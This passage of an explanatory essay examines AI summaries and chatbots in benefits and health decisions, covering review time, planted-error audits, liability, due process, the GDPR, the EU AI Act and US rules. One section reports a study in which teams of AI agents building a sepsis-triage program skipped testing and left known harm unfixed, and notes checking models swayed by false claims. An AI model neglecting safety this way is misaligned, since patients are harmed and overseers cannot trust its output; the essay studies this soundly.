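An examiner who doubts an invented fact in Calder's summary can search the file for it. But if the summary leaves out the note about standing, nothing in it prompts the examiner to check page 640, where the note appears.

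Omissions also seem to be more common than hallucinations. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten doctors gave 147 sets of comments on AI summaries of patients' records. They generally liked the summaries, but reported missing information more often than invented information. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, Asgari and colleagues found a hallucination rate of 1.47% and an omission rate of 3.45% for AI-written notes.

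People also leave things out. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians compared AI-written and clinician-written summaries of 70 simulated patient records. They rated the AI's version higher in 25 cases, partly because it had not omitted important information. Review can also remove many errors. *For the record* cites a study in which it reduced clinically significant errors in notes made with speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Whether an agency's reviewers can do the same depends partly on how much time they have.

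### How many minutes are left for checking

Suppose a benefits examiner works 450 minutes a day on 60-page files. Each page takes a minute to read, and deciding the claim and writing the letter take another 30 minutes per file. Without software, a file takes 90 minutes and the examiner finishes five a day.

The agency then introduces summaries that take five minutes to read. A file now takes 35 minutes, plus any time the examiner spends checking the summary against the source. Suppose 5% of summaries omit a decisive fact that appears on one page of the source. The examiner picks pages to check at random and always notices the fact on reaching it. The table shows what happens over a year of 220 working days as the agency raises its daily quota.

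| Files per day | Minutes left for checking each file | Chance of reading the crucial page | Omissions in a year | Omissions missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55 | 92% | 55 | 5 |
| 6 | 40 | 67% | 66 | 22 |
| 8 | 21 | 35% | 88 | 57 |
| 10 | 10 | 17% | 110 | 92 |
| 12 | 2.5 | 4% | 132 | 127 |

At ten files a day, the agency has doubled its output and can truthfully say that a person reviews every summary, but the examiner misses five of every six omissions. The same ten minutes might be enough to check ten statements against their page references, which would expose most inventions. Searching the whole file for omissions would take the full 60 minutes, bringing the total to 95 minutes per file, five more than without the summary.

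A good examiner would do better than these odds by going straight to the medical reports, and people who read all 60 pages also miss things. Better models would reduce the 5%. Even so, the quota conflicts with the check, because the time an examiner spends rereading reduces the time the summary saves.

It is easy to underestimate how long review takes. *For the record* cites a simulation in which clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft note. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) studied a New York health system where software gave staff more to review by drafting a reply to every patient message, even though 80% of the messages received no reply.

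### Designing a review that works

In *Rethinking the Loop*, a brief from the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub, Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025) set out what reviewers of benefits decisions need. They acknowledge that little research exists on what human oversight should look like in practice, so their advice is partly informed judgment.

One recommendation is to experiment with having staff form their own view before they see the software's. The brief cites research in which wrong advice had less influence on people who did this. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested the order with 70 US doctors and a customised version of GPT-4. Doctors who saw the model's opinion first scored 85%. Those who judged first scored 75% on their own and 82% after seeing the model's opinion, which was not significantly different from 85%.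 The trial included no planted errors, so it could not properly test whether judging first protects people from bad advice.

In the trial, doctors' answers also influenced the model's. When doctors pasted in their own answers along with the case, the model's supposedly independent list included all three of their diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases, compared with 3% when the model was not given any answers. An agency that wants two independent opinions must therefore obtain each without revealing the other.

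Having caseworkers judge a case before they see the model's output suits a model that recommends an outcome. It is much less practical when the model writes summaries, because a caseworker has to read the file to form an independent view, and the summary is supposed to shorten that reading.

According to the research reviewed in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone, but they can also increase it. Page references make checking easier, while a confident paragraph of reasons may only make a wrong answer more persuasive.

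An agency can measure how well its reviewers catch errors by planting some, as the medical trials did. Suppose it secretly alters 50 summaries, reviewers catch 30 of the alterations, and someone corrects the rest before any decision goes out. The catch rate is about 60%, so if the same reviewers corrected 120 real errors in that period, there were probably about 200, and they missed 80. With only 50 planted errors, the number of real errors missed could plausibly be from 40 to 140. The estimate also depends on the planted errors being as hard to spot as the real ones, so they should include omissions.

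Random audits measure the errors that remain after review. The auditor should read the whole source before the summary, and should also check the final decision. Experts checked an estimated 0.3% of asylum summaries. Even a much larger sample would leave most individual errors uncorrected, but it could show whether a quota is too high or a new model version is worse.

Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban also recommend that agencies add staff as the number of algorithmic decisions grows, and avoid rewarding speed. When an agency cannot review decisions in time, they suggest that it consider presuming in the applicant's favour. This would protect people from losing income because of a backlog, but the agency would have to accept some wrong approvals.

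Reviewers need the power to disagree with the software, as well as the time to do so. The brief asks agencies to state whether staff may overrule the software completely or only adjust its result within a margin, and whether they must justify the change. If accepting a recommendation takes one click and rejecting it takes a written explanation, a tired reviewer has a reason to accept. A rule like Medicare's, which requires a clinician to review every refusal, protects patients only if the clinician can open the records and approve the treatment.

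The brief advises managers to investigate when staff suddenly overrule the software less often. The software may have improved, or staff may have stopped checking its output. Managers could tell which by planting errors and seeing whether staff catch them.

### Machines that check machines

Software can compare a summary with 900 pages far faster than an examiner can, so a second model could check for errors and omissions. Some evidence suggests that this can help a human reviewer. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations to 72 doctors trained in AI. Half of the recommendations contained serious planted errors. Some doctors also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating for each case, based on the average judgment of three models from different families.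 Those doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest, though the true gain could be as small as 1.4 points or as large as 13.9.

*Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) found that a false claim from an earlier screening could change a checking model's verdict even when the model could inspect the evidence. Suppressing the influence of such claims also removed some helpful corrections.

Using several copies of a model together raises another problem. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (*Aligning AI Teams*, 2026) asked AI agents to build a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep costs low, but it could not do both. The researchers compared a single agent with a team of nine running on the same model, in which a manager divided the work among eight coders.

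With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the teams' programs caught sepsis cases at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, and less likely to fix the harm when they found it. Across the models, these differences accounted for most of the gap. Each agent tended to keep to its own part of the job, so none took responsibility for the safety of the whole program.

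Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when their instructions emphasised safety. The most reliable remedy was to name one coder as safety lead, with authority to change anyone's work, and have the manager write a safety document for the whole team. Naming a lead without the document helped less consistently.

The size of the problem varied greatly. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. The study used only Anthropic's models and did not test them on checking case files. An agency that plans to have one agent summarise claims and another review them would need to test the two together, because good results from either alone would not show how the pair performs.

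## Who answers for a wrong decision

Suppose an AI summary of Ruth Calder's file leaves out page 640, the physiotherapist's note about standing. The same model recommends refusing her claim, the examiner approves the recommendation, and Calder gets a letter stating that she can do lighter work. The table shows what each party knew and controlled, and what Calder could recover from that party.

| Party | What it knows | What it controls | What Calder could recover from it |
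|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | How the model performs on general tests | The model, its updates and the terms of sale | Very little, because she has no contract with the company and has lost only income |
| Software vendor | The prompt, and how the software searches and cuts files | Both of these, plus page references and logs | Very little, for the same reasons |
| Agency | Its error rate, if it has measured it | Whether to use the tool, how fast examiners must work and who checks them | Her benefits, including back payments, if she wins her appeal |
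| Examiner | The summary, and as much of the file as time allows | The signature | Usually nothing |
| Calder | How long she can stand, but probably not that the agency used a model | Whether to appeal | Nothing: she bears the cost until someone corrects the decision |

The agency could sue the vendor for breach of contract. But if the contract never set a standard of accuracy, an omission may not breach it.

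An appeal would give Calder the money she should have had, but it would not compensate her if she lost her home in the meantime. In *Schweiker v. Chilicky* (1988), the US Supreme Court refused to let people whose disability benefits had been wrongly stopped sue the responsible officials for damages. Michigan's claimants met similar obstacles when they sued officials and contractors in federal court over the automated fraud findings. Ho and colleagues recount that the court would not let them sue as a class because they had lost money in different ways, which left only four claimants in the case. Judges dismissed the claims about faulty software because the claimants had not suffered the kind of damage such claims require. The agency's supervisors had qualified immunity, which protects American officials unless earlier cases had clearly established that their conduct was unlawful. The settlement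 that eventually paid claimants came from a separate case against the state.

A new EU directive on product liability, which covers software sold from 9 December 2026, makes European law slightly more generous to claimants. It allows claims for injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, but not for financial loss alone. A patient who fell ill because an AI scribe recorded the wrong drug might therefore have a claim against the supplier, but a person who only lost benefits would not.

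### Is anyone to blame?

People normally hold a manufacturer or operator responsible for a machine because that person could predict and control its behaviour. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that when a machine derives its own rules from data, there may be nobody with enough control over its actions to deserve the blame. Society must then, he argued, either give up such machines or accept a gap in responsibility. In Calder's case, even the developer could not have predicted that the model would leave out page 640.

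Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, was more worried that blame would fall on the wrong person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) is named after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish described how a human operator with little control over an automated system can take the blame for its failure, which protects the system and the organisation behind it. One of her examples was the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, where much of the blame went to pilots who had been struggling with confusing automation. An examiner with ten minutes to check a summary of a long file is in a similar position, as is an Ontario doctor who answers for every word of an AI-written note but cannot inspect the software.

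Lawyers can reply to Matthias that the agency made the decision and must answer for it. A Canadian tribunal took this view of a company in 2024. Jake Moffatt had asked Air Canada's chatbot about fares after his grandmother died, and it wrongly told him that he could claim a bereavement discount after buying a full-price ticket. According to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026), the airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and ordered the airline to pay.

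The reply is persuasive even on Matthias's own terms. Nobody can predict which summary will omit a decisive fact, but an agency can measure how often it happens. If 5% of summaries do so and the agency produces 100,000 a year, it has chosen to give its examiners about 5,000 faulty ones. Managers can fairly take the blame for that choice or, if they never measured the rate, for failing to measure it.

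But an agency may be legally responsible for a wrong decision and never be held to account. Calder first has to suspect a mistake and appeal. Even if she wins, the judge may never learn that the summary was faulty. Nobody doubted which department had raised the false Robodebt debts, yet only about one in 2,000 reached the tribunal. The gap in these cases is mainly in enforcement. The lawyers' reply doesn't resolve Elish's concern, because an agency that accepts formal responsibility can still discipline the examiner and keep the quota.

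### What due process requires

The US Constitution forbids the government to take property without due process, and courts treat benefits that a person already receives as property. Whether applicants like Calder have the same protection is less settled. The leading case, *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), concerned the same disability programme. George Eldridge wanted a hearing before his payments stopped, and the Supreme Court ruled that a hearing afterwards was enough. It weighed three factors:

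1. How much the person stands to lose.
2. The risk that the existing procedure will take it away wrongly, and how far additional safeguards would reduce that risk.
3. The government's interests, including the cost of those safeguards.

Ho and colleagues argue that an agency cannot weigh these factors for an AI system it has not evaluated, because it does not know the system's risk of error. Suppose an agency uses AI summaries to review 100,000 people's benefits, and could pay $4 million a year for a second official to read every file in full. If the summaries cause 50 wrongful terminations, preventing each one would cost $80,000, assuming the second reader catches them all. If they cause 2,000, the cost falls to $2,000 each. A court might reasonably excuse the agency from the expense in the first case and require it in the second, but an agency that has never tested the summaries cannot tell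 which case it is in.

The same argument can rest on ordinary administrative law, which forbids "arbitrary and capricious" decisions. An agency breaks this rule if it ignores an important part of a problem, and the error rate of a system that affects people's income is plainly important. Ho and colleagues also draw support from federal purchasing rules, which let agencies require that a supplier's first product pass a test before they commit to buying more. States are often less demanding. California requires a review after computing contracts worth more than $500,000, but the form has only yes-or-no boxes for whether the work was on time, stayed within budget and met the contract's other requirements.

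No court appears to have adopted the full argument. Judges are reluctant to order agencies to conduct particular studies, and litigation tends to focus on what happened to the people who sued. Michigan's federal case depended largely on the exact wording of the notices that claimants received, and barely addressed how the state could have designed a better system or supervised its contractors.

Ho and colleagues also take seriously the objection that agencies rarely evaluate their human staff this way. If only AI needs testing, an agency might keep a bad manual system to avoid the tests. Missouri's food aid office had too few staff to interview applicants and then refused people because they had not been interviewed. A federal judge found that this violated due process and ordered monitoring of the office's performance. Ho and colleagues would therefore match the amount of testing to the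 risk, exempt small pilots with good safeguards, and let an agency measure its staff's accuracy while it introduces the software. With those limits, the requirement seems reasonable. A summary tool for disability claims would need a realistic trial, while software that only straightens scanned pages would need little more than spot checks.

People claiming benefits in Britain have a more direct right to reasons. Counsel, a magazine for barristers, explains that benefits regulations entitle claimants to a written explanation of any decision they can appeal. An official who cannot explain a decision may also struggle to show that the department considered its effect on equality, as the law requires. But these duties concern the decision, and a department can often meet them without mentioning the software.

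### When software makes the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly serious effects. Exceptions cover contracts, explicit consent and decisions that national law authorises with suitable safeguards. The rules are stricter for sensitive data such as medical records.

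An organisation could try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a score and the bank had made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the woman would have had no effective protection, because the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA would not have had to explain it.

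A second ruling, in February 2025, dealt with what a person must be told about an automated decision. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her credit poor. The court held that she was entitled to know the procedure and principles actually used to reach her result, in a form she could understand. A complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result might be. If Dun & Bradstreet claimed that the information was a trade secret, it had to show it to the regulator or court, which would decide how much she could see.

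The court suggested something like rerunning a file with altered facts, so an agency that used a language model could follow the suggestion by running that test and giving Calder the results.

The reasoning in SCHUFA could also cover a model that recommends refusing a claim, if officials almost always follow its recommendations. To prove that they do, a claimant would need the agency's figures on how often officials overrule the model. A summary written by a model is harder to bring under Article 22, even if the official reads nothing else, because it contains no score or recommendation.

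The UK has loosened its version of the rule. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose provisions on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, generally allows significant automated decisions if people can learn about them, comment on them, contest them and obtain human intervention. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, which includes the health records in a disability claim. These rules apply only to decisions made with "no meaningful human involvement". The official who signs a refusal after reading an inaccurate summary has probably been involved enough that the rules don't apply.

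An older British law, section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998, is clearer about who is responsible. It lets a computer make benefit decisions if an official is responsible for the computer's operation. Counsel suggests that fully automated decisions with little oversight could breach the section, because nobody would really be exercising that responsibility. The official would presumably need some way to test the system. Otherwise the law would make the official a crumple zone, blamed for errors they had no means of catching.

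Secrecy makes all of these rights harder to use. In September 2025, a register kept by the Public Law Project, a British legal charity, listed nine automated tools in welfare administration. The charity rated six as low in transparency and three as medium.

### The EU's high-risk rules and their new dates

The EU's AI Act regulates systems before they harm anyone. Its high-risk list includes AI that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits and services, including health care, or to reduce, withdraw or reclaim them. It also includes AI that assesses risk and sets prices for individual health insurance. The list would cover much of a benefits agency's decision software. Whether it covers a private insurer's tool for deciding whether to pay for an operation is less clear, because no public authority uses the tool and it doesn't set the price of a policy.

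Suppliers of high-risk systems must document them, make them accurate enough for their purpose, build in logging and let people oversee them effectively. The act also requires suppliers to account for the risk of automation bias in their designs. Agencies must assign trained staff to oversee the systems, keep the logs for at least six months and tell people when the systems are used on them. Public bodies must also assess the likely effects on fundamental rights before first using a system.

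None of these duties applies yet. They were due to begin in August 2026, but an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus came into force on 27 July (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026) and moved the date for systems on this list to 2 December 2027 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). The delay covers migration as well as access to essential services. The amendment also clarifies a grace period for systems already on the market (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). The original act gave older systems used by public authorities until August 2030. An agency that buys a tool in 2026 could therefore use it for several years before the rules apply.

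The act also gives people a right to an explanation of the part a high-risk system played in a decision about them. This would help Calder more than the usual duty to give reasons, because the agency would have to disclose that it used a model and what the model did. But the right depends on the high-risk classification, so it is unlikely to be much use before December 2027.

The law may also apply to the model's developer. Draft guidance from the European Commission would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its supplier consistently excludes high-risk uses in its technical documents, marketing and contracts, according to Paul Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*. A developer that forbids benefits decisions in its terms of service but advertises the model to benefits agencies would not meet this condition. If the developer does exclude such uses and an agency adapts the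 model to assess claims anyway, the act can treat the agency as the supplier, with all of a supplier's duties. An agency that writes its own prompt may not realise it has taken on these duties.

### American rules for agencies and insurers

US federal agencies follow an April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office. It classes AI as high-impact when the output is a "principal basis" for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them, train the people who oversee them and offer a way to seek human review. They had a year to make each system comply or stop using it, although senior officials can grant waivers.

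The companion memorandum on purchasing, as Ho and colleagues describe it, says agencies should test competing products before choosing one, preferably on government systems, and write contracts that let them keep evaluating the one they choose. If an update makes the system worse, the agency should require the vendor to restore the previous version, which would help an agency whose supplier replaces the model without warning. But the memorandum is an instruction to officials and does not by itself give Calder a right to sue. It also does not bind state agencies, such as Nevada's, that run unemployment insurance with their own tools.

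Several states have passed laws about refusals by health insurers. California's law, in force since January 2025, lets insurers use AI to handle requests for treatment, but only a doctor or another qualified clinician may refuse a request as medically unnecessary. The clinician has to consider the patient's own history and circumstances, and regulators can inspect the software. The law does not specify whether reading an AI summary of the history is enough.

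Texas went further in 2025 and barred reviewers from using an automated system to make a refusal "wholly or partly". The ban seems to cover software that recommends refusals, but it may not cover software that only summarizes records. Since July 2026, Arizona has required an insurer's medical director to review each refusal individually and use independent medical judgment.

Texas and Arizona are also among the six states in Medicare's WISeR pilot. State insurance laws generally do not govern Medicare, so patients in the pilot depend on the federal rule that a clinician must review every refusal. That rule does not change how Medicare pays the contractors.

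### Where the rules stop

Most of these laws cover systems that make or strongly influence a decision. The table compares how they would apply to a model that recommends refusing a claim and to one that only summarises the file for an official.

| Rule | Position in December 2026 | Model recommends a refusal | Model only summarises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to give reasons | In force | Covers the official's reasons, and usually not the recommendation | Covers the official's reasons, and usually not the summary |
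| GDPR Article 22 | In force | Applies if officials draw strongly on the recommendation | Probably does not apply |
| UK's 2025 data act | In force | Applies if no person is meaningfully involved | Rarely applies |
| EU high-risk rules | Apply from 2 December 2027 | Likely to apply | Disputed |
| US federal high-impact rules | In force for federal agencies | Apply if the output is a principal basis for the decision | Depends on how far officials rely on the summary |
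| California's insurance law | In force | A clinician must still decide | A clinician must still decide |

How the EU AI Act applies to summaries is disputed because it exempts some systems that perform only a "preparatory task" and do not materially influence the outcome. The act's introduction gives indexing, searching and translating documents as examples. A supplier could argue that summarising is similar, but a summary replaces the original text, which is why the barristers objected to the Home Office's asylum tools. The exemption also does not cover systems that profile people, and a summary that assesses Calder's capacity for work might count as profiling.

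The answers to many of these questions depend on how much of the file examiners read. The summary is in practice a principal basis for the decision if examiners routinely decide from it, whatever the agency calls it, but probably not if they read the whole file. An agency can't reliably tell which rules it must follow if it has never measured how much its staff read.

Data protection law may offer another route. A summary of Calder's medical history contains personal data, so a European claimant in her position could normally ask for a copy and have false statements corrected. The copy could expose an omission that the refusal letter would not show. But the claimant would have to know that the summary existed, and governments can restrict access in some fields, including immigration in the UK. Agencies could instead send the summary with the decision. Claimants know their own histories, and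 each would have only one summary to check.

### Wrong information before a claim begins

A person can also miss out on a benefit without any agency refusing it. If a chatbot wrongly tells a grandmother that she does not qualify, she may never apply, and then she would have no decision to appeal.

The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, tested how well language models answer questions about public services. For *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026) collected 2,781 pages from gov.uk, the British government's website, and had a language model turn them into 22,066 questions with answers. The questions imitated the way people write on forums such as Reddit. The researchers ran most models on 7,355 questions and OpenAI's commercial models on only 500, though news reports often give the figure of 22,066.

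Another model then split each answer into separate claims and checked them against the expected answer. The score combined the share of claims that were supported with the share of expected facts that the answer covered. If the expected answer contained ten facts and a model's answer contained 20 claims, ten of which were supported and together covered all ten facts, it would score 50% on the first measure, 100% on the second and 67% overall.

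Average scores ranged from 75% to 87%, with Claude 4.5 Haiku highest, but individual scores varied widely. GPT-5.2 had a median score of 96% but an average of 81%. A model would get almost exactly these figures if 85% of its answers scored 96% and the other 15% scored zero. Someone who asked GPT-5.2 three or four easy questions would probably be impressed, and might then trust it on a question it got badly wrong.

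No model declined to answer more than 1.4% of the questions, and one answered all of them. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* gives two examples of wrong answers. Llama 3.1 8B said that a parent needs a court order to add a former partner's name to a child's birth certificate, which could have sent someone to court for no reason. GPT-OSS-20B said that Guardian's Allowance, which is paid to people raising a child whose parents have died, was available only if the child had died.

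The scores are only a rough guide to accuracy. A model wrote the expected answers and a small model did the grading, although people checked samples of both. The grading may also have been generous. Claude's answers made 17 more claims on average than the expected answers, which were only about 500 characters long and so probably could not have supported most of those claims. The models tested were small or are now old, and the researchers did not give them the relevant government pages. A current chatbot that searches gov.uk before answering should do better.

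Asking for shorter answers is not a reliable fix. When Majithia and colleagues showed the models three examples of concise answers, most models wrote less, but several scored lower. The Open Data Institute concludes that no advice is better than bad advice on these questions. That is true for someone who would otherwise read the official page or phone an adviser, but less obviously so for someone who would otherwise guess.

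The British government has been testing its own chatbot. More than 10,000 people asked it 26,000 questions in two public pilots, according to the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). The government can limit an official chatbot to official pages and correct it for everyone at once. But people have more reason to trust an official chatbot, so its mistakes may do more harm.

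### Who pays for a chatbot's mistake

Moffatt recovered money because the airline ran the chatbot. People who rely on a general chatbot usually bear the loss themselves, as several Australian cases show. A former Aldi employee claimed unfair dismissal although he was three days short of the required six months of service. His AI-generated filings kept using the wrong date after the tribunal pointed out the problem. He ended up A$1,230 poorer, according to Information Age's *AI advice leaves worker $1,230 poorer*.

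In another case, a worker named Deysel used ChatGPT to prepare a claim that he filed almost 900 days after a 21-day deadline. Mondaq's *Use of AI criticised by FWC* notes that the claim had many other weaknesses, but that the chatbot's poor advice may have encouraged him to bring it. In late 2026 a New South Wales ruling went against a firm that had missed a deadline after ChatGPT gave it a wrong address. The rule that holds an agency responsible for its software also holds these users responsible, because they chose the tool and filed the papers. A large firm can reasonably be expected to check an address, but the rule is harsher on a claimant who cannot afford a lawyer and has no easy way to tell a good answer from a bad one.

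People who rely on official advice are not always protected if it is wrong, either. In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), Charles Richmond, a retired welder, had asked a federal employee how much he could earn without losing his disability pension. The employee gave him an out-of-date rule, and he lost six months of payments by relying on it. The US Supreme Court ruled that wrong advice could not oblige the government to pay money Congress had not authorised. The same reasoning would probably apply to advice from a federal agency's chatbot, so an American misled by a chatbot could recover money from an airline in circumstances where the government would owe nothing.

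Agencies can reduce this unfairness without waiting for a court ruling. They could keep a record of each chatbot conversation and give the user a copy. Where the law lets officials extend a deadline for good reason, they could accept a wrong answer from the agency's chatbot as a good reason.
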